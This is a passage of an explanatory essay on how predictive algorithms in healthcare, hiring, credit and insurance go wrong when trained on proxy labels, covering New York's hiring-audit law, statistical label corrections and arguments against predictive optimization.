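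CMS sent letters to four of the six companies in the first three months. It told Virtix of "denial patterns that raise questions", and told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Virtix called such difficulties normal for a pilot, in a statement quoted in OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Finding out would require independent clinicians to review a sample of approved and refused requests and follow the patients.

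### New York City's hiring audits

These audits happened because a journalist, a campaigner, a hospital or a prosecutor chose to investigate. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and to publish a summary.

Under the rules, the auditor of a tool that selects candidates divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The result is the *impact ratio*, which the auditor reports by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

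Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with an unflattering ratio can therefore avoid publishing it by concluding that the law doesn't apply.

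City enforcement has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

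A fully compliant audit would still not examine the target, because the calculation doesn't involve job performance. A tool that scored applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, the best possible result. The electronics chain's sales label understates the work of older staff, but the chain could still publish a good audit because the law doesn't require a comparison by age.

A low ratio can prompt someone to ask about the label, but a biased label doesn't always produce a low ratio for the group it disadvantages. In the hospital example, Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the hospital selected them about one and a half times as often as White patients. A New York-style audit would have given Black patients a ratio of 1 and White patients a ratio of about 0.65, so the score would have appeared to favour Black patients.

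## What can be done once a mismatch is found?

An organisation that has been predicting the wrong thing can replace the label, correct it statistically, change the inputs or cut-offs, search for a different model, or stop predicting. Nearly all of these options work better if somebody has measured the intended outcome for at least some people.

### A better label

Replacing the label is the most direct remedy. In the hospital case, a label that combined health with spending removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. Diabetes is a cleaner example because a better label exists. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used a US health survey of 18,000 adults that recorded both a blood test and whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and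 Hispanic patients, even though race was one of its inputs. The better label counts anyone with a positive blood test or a diagnosis, and a model trained on it was well calibrated in every group. This is partly because the researchers tested the model against the same label, but the blood test does at least find people who rarely see a doctor.

Any replacement label is also a proxy, but to reduce the bias, its errors only need to differ less between groups. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example uses a label that averages spending with an accurate measure of need, valuing each unit of need at $1,000. Each unit of need in group B then adds $875 to the label instead of $750. The label is still too low for group B, but if the hospital gives its 800 places to the people with the highest scores, each group gets 400, the same as if it ranked people by need.

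Averaging labels helps less if they share a flaw. For example, spending and diagnoses both depend on seeing a doctor. The cost of testing is another obstacle. The survey could test everyone's blood, but a clinic has results only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

### Correcting the label statistically

An organisation that has good measurements for only a few people can use them to estimate how often its label is wrong. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, developed a method for yes-or-no labels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people without a condition whom the records wrongly list as having it, and $\beta$ the share of people with the condition whom the records miss. If someone's true chance of having the condition is $p^*$, the chance that the records say so is

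$$p = (1-\beta)\,p^* + \alpha\,(1-p^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^* = \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a recorded chance of 40% means a true chance of 50%. The researchers build this correction into training by changing the penalty for each wrong prediction so that the average penalty on the flawed labels equals the average penalty on correct ones.

They also allow the error rates to depend on whether a person received treatment. In the data released by the 2019 hospital team, 37% of lower-need patients outside the care programme were wrongly classed as high-need based on their spending, compared with 64% of those in it. Closer supervision probably raised the enrolled patients' costs.

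Somebody has to supply $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They can be worked out from two "anchors", such as a patient known to be at no risk and another who is certain to have the condition. The condition's overall frequency can replace either one. In a simulation with 60,000 cases, the researchers measured how often each model was right about the true outcome:

| False positives and false negatives in the label | No correction for label error | Corrected, error rates known | Corrected, error rates estimated | Trained on the true outcome |
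|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 40% | 51.4% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| 10% and 30% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| 20% and 20% | 75.1% | 72.5% | 66.6% | 77.0% |
| 30% and 10% | 67.8% | 74.3% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| 40% and 0% | 61.9% | 75.0% | 64.6% | 76.9% |

Correction with known error rates helped in every case except when the two kinds of error were equally common. With estimated rates, it beat doing nothing in only three of the five cases, and by less than a point in one of those. The anchors were exactly right in this simulation, which is unlikely in practice. Guerdan and colleagues also tested the method on data from a 2008 lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, to which they added label errors. The method did badly when it relied on the anchor assumption that some people were certain to be diagnosed with a chronic condition, because the highest risk was about 85%. An analyst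 with only the flawed labels could not have discovered this.

A more basic limitation for proxy-target bias is that, among people who receive the same treatment, the method uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every group. The researchers acknowledge that this simplification doesn't suit the hospital case and suggest combining their method with group-specific error rates. An analyst would then need anchors for every group.

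In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) allow the error to vary from the start. In a Bayesian model, the analyst states a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and the data narrow these ranges where they can. Their main example starts from an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. In the model, each person has a hidden severity of illness, and a doctor diagnoses them only when that severity passes a threshold. The researchers used the two percentages to set a higher threshold for uninsured people.

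They then checked the predictions against blood tests. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse. The Bayesian model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true outcome.

The model also did well on the simulated policing example, but the researchers knew the true values and centred their priors on them. When they deliberately misstated how neighbourhood policing relates to offending, the predictions were again biased by neighbourhood. Nobody knows the true relationship for real crime, so the model is more useful there for showing how much its predictions depend on what is assumed. The diabetes correction worked because health researchers had already blood-tested a national sample.

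### Fewer inputs and separate cut-offs

Removing inputs takes little work, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that it can improve a score when the label is biased. But it can do harm when the label is sound. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race out of the model trained on their better diabetes label, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a screening that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients got one that was likely not worthwhile. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its label is biased before it decides to remove race.

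Another option is to keep the score but give each group its own cut-off. In the two-group hospital, cut-offs of $7,000 for group A and $5,250 for group B would admit everyone with a need of 7 or more. This works because spending ranks people correctly within each group and the hospital knows the size of the gap between groups.

Cut-offs chosen to equalise another quantity, such as the share of each group screened, can make decisions worse. Screening for diabetes is worthwhile once a patient's risk reaches about 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that screening the same share of every group would mean screening White patients from a risk of about 1% but Asian patients only from about 2.5%. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some White patients would have an unnecessary one.

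Separate cut-offs by race are also legally risky in the United States, where courts often apply heightened scrutiny to decisions that explicitly use race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call this standard notoriously difficult to satisfy. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that a statistical correction that uses a protected characteristic raises the same problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race, as a lower cut-off for Black applicants would. The 2026 Regulation B rule removed the effects test, which had given lenders a reason to look for less harmful alternatives. Replacing the label should be easier to defend, because everyone can then be scored under one rule that doesn't use race.

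### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which is known as *model multiplicity*. Some will have smaller gaps between groups than others. Digital Government Hub, an online library of resources on public services, summarises an academic argument that the law should require developers to search for these "less discriminatory algorithms". Such a search can reduce disparities with little or no loss of accuracy.

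The search for a fairer model can fail if it measures accuracy against a biased label. In the two-group hospital, the model that uses only diagnoses treats the groups alike and explains 91% of the variation in spending. The model that also uses group membership explains 100%. A search that allowed a loss of only one or two percentage points would reject the fairer model.

The measure of disparity can also be misleading. Black patients in the 2019 study qualified for the programme at a higher rate than White patients, but the difference was smaller than their illness warranted. Equalising selection rates would therefore have taken places away from Black patients.

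Developers can avoid both problems by using a better measure to judge the models. The hospital could check how well each model predicts chronic conditions and draw the diagnostic chart for each. A sample of blood tests too small to train a diabetes model might still be large enough to choose between trained ones.

### The case against predicting at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that many of these systems should not exist. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. Credit and hospital scores fit this definition, but toxicity scores don't, because they don't predict a future event. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely.

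Developers generally promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The argument is that seven recurring flaws undermine these promises:

1. *Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.* A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra support won't keep her enrolled.
2. *The label never fully matches the intended outcome.* This undermines the claim of accuracy and, if the mismatch varies by group, the claim of fairness too.
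3. *The people being scored differ from those in the training data.* The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about detention before trial, drew on 1.5 million US cases. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts detain too many people.
4. *People's lives are hard to predict.* A model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
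5. *Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance.* If recorded reoffending is more common in one group, a calibrated score can't also have equal false positive rates.
6. *People need a way to challenge mistakes.* Explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the promised savings.
7. *People respond to the score.* A proposed US score would have prioritised kidney patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, so they would have had less reason to look after their kidneys.

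Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems fail by their developers' own standards, so developers should have to justify a system before using it. They called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, but wrote in the abstract of the 2024 published version that it fails "on its own terms".

The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance score, it is partial or circumstantial for all seven, which the researchers attribute to company secrecy and a shortage of research. Some of the flaws also apply to decisions made without a model. A loan officer can't observe creditworthiness either, and may judge it by an applicant's accent or clothes. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if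 every alternative were worse. They also ask for less justification when the stakes are low, as with holiday adverts.

### Do people decide any better?

When predictions are scored against recorded outcomes, people usually do no better than a formula. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes two large reviews. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared people with formulas on 136 predictions. The formula was at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and people were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Of the 48 predictions Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) examined, 52% favoured the formula and 10% favoured people.

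Recht accepts these results but argues that the formula wins almost by definition. The comparisons measure average success at predicting a recorded outcome, which a statistical rule is designed to maximise. A biased label makes the comparison even less fair. If a psychiatrist correctly predicts that a man on parole will commit another crime, but the police never catch him, the prediction counts as a mistake. A formula trained on past arrests doesn't have this disadvantage, because it learns to predict arrests rather than crimes.

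Fewer comparisons use an outcome closer to the intended one. In the 2019 hospital study, selecting patients by predicted illness would have corrected more of the score's bias than the doctors did. This supports using a model with a better label over relying on the doctors' judgement, but it doesn't support using the spending model. In child welfare, Wang and colleagues cite research on a Pennsylvania county's tool for choosing which families to investigate. The tool's recommendations had a wider racial gap than decisions made before the county adopted it, although the gap alone doesn't show which children needed help.

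Leaving the decision to a person still requires defining the intended outcome. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) argues that if nobody can define a correct answer, nobody should be trying to evaluate decisions. A critic who says that medical need is impossible to define therefore can't also claim that doctors judge it better than a model.

Besides human judgement, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing prediction with simple published categories, such as those US states used to allocate early COVID-19 vaccines. Age bands reflected the risk of death, but health workers went near the front partly in recognition of the danger they had faced. People could understand these rules, argue about them, and estimate when their turn would come. The categories were still proxies, and well-organised groups can lobby for favourable ones.

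Another suggestion is a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A hospital could fill places in a care programme by drawing names from all patients with at least four chronic conditions. Comparing the winners with the losers would show how much the programme helped, as Oregon's lottery let researchers study the effects of health insurance. Wang and colleagues warn that lotteries may be unsuitable for decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more.

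### What the documentation would need to say

Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that companies selling hiring tools advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts job performance. Better documentation would name the intended outcome, explain why the label is a valid measure of that outcome for each group, and report results by group on at least one other measure.

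Researchers have proposed parts of this. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* offers questions to help teams consider, and record, whether a prediction task is legitimate and the data suit it. Wang and colleagues provide 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment, with two to five on each of the seven flaws. On their project website, Wang and colleagues also list what each of their eight systems is supposed to predict, what it actually predicts and how organisations use the result. Three of the entries are:

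| System | Intended outcome | Recorded label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optum's Impact Pro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Who joins a high-risk health programme |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to offer a loan, and at what rate |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what price |

Even this much detail is useful because it gives a reader of the Velogica entry good reason to ask what "risk" means. A lapsed policy may cost the insurer money, but it doesn't mean the customer was in poor health.

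However, naming and justifying the target would not have been enough to reveal the problem with the hospital score. Its developer could have named health need as the intended outcome, listed next year's spending as the label, and given the reasonable-sounding explanation that sicker patients cost more. The problem would have become obvious only if the documentation had also included results by race on another measure, such as chronic conditions.

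No published trial appears to have tested whether such fields lead developers to choose better labels or help readers notice bad ones. Developers could also choose a second measure with the same flaw as the label, such as the number of doctor's appointments. A hospital buying a score could prevent this by choosing the second measure itself and writing it into the contract.
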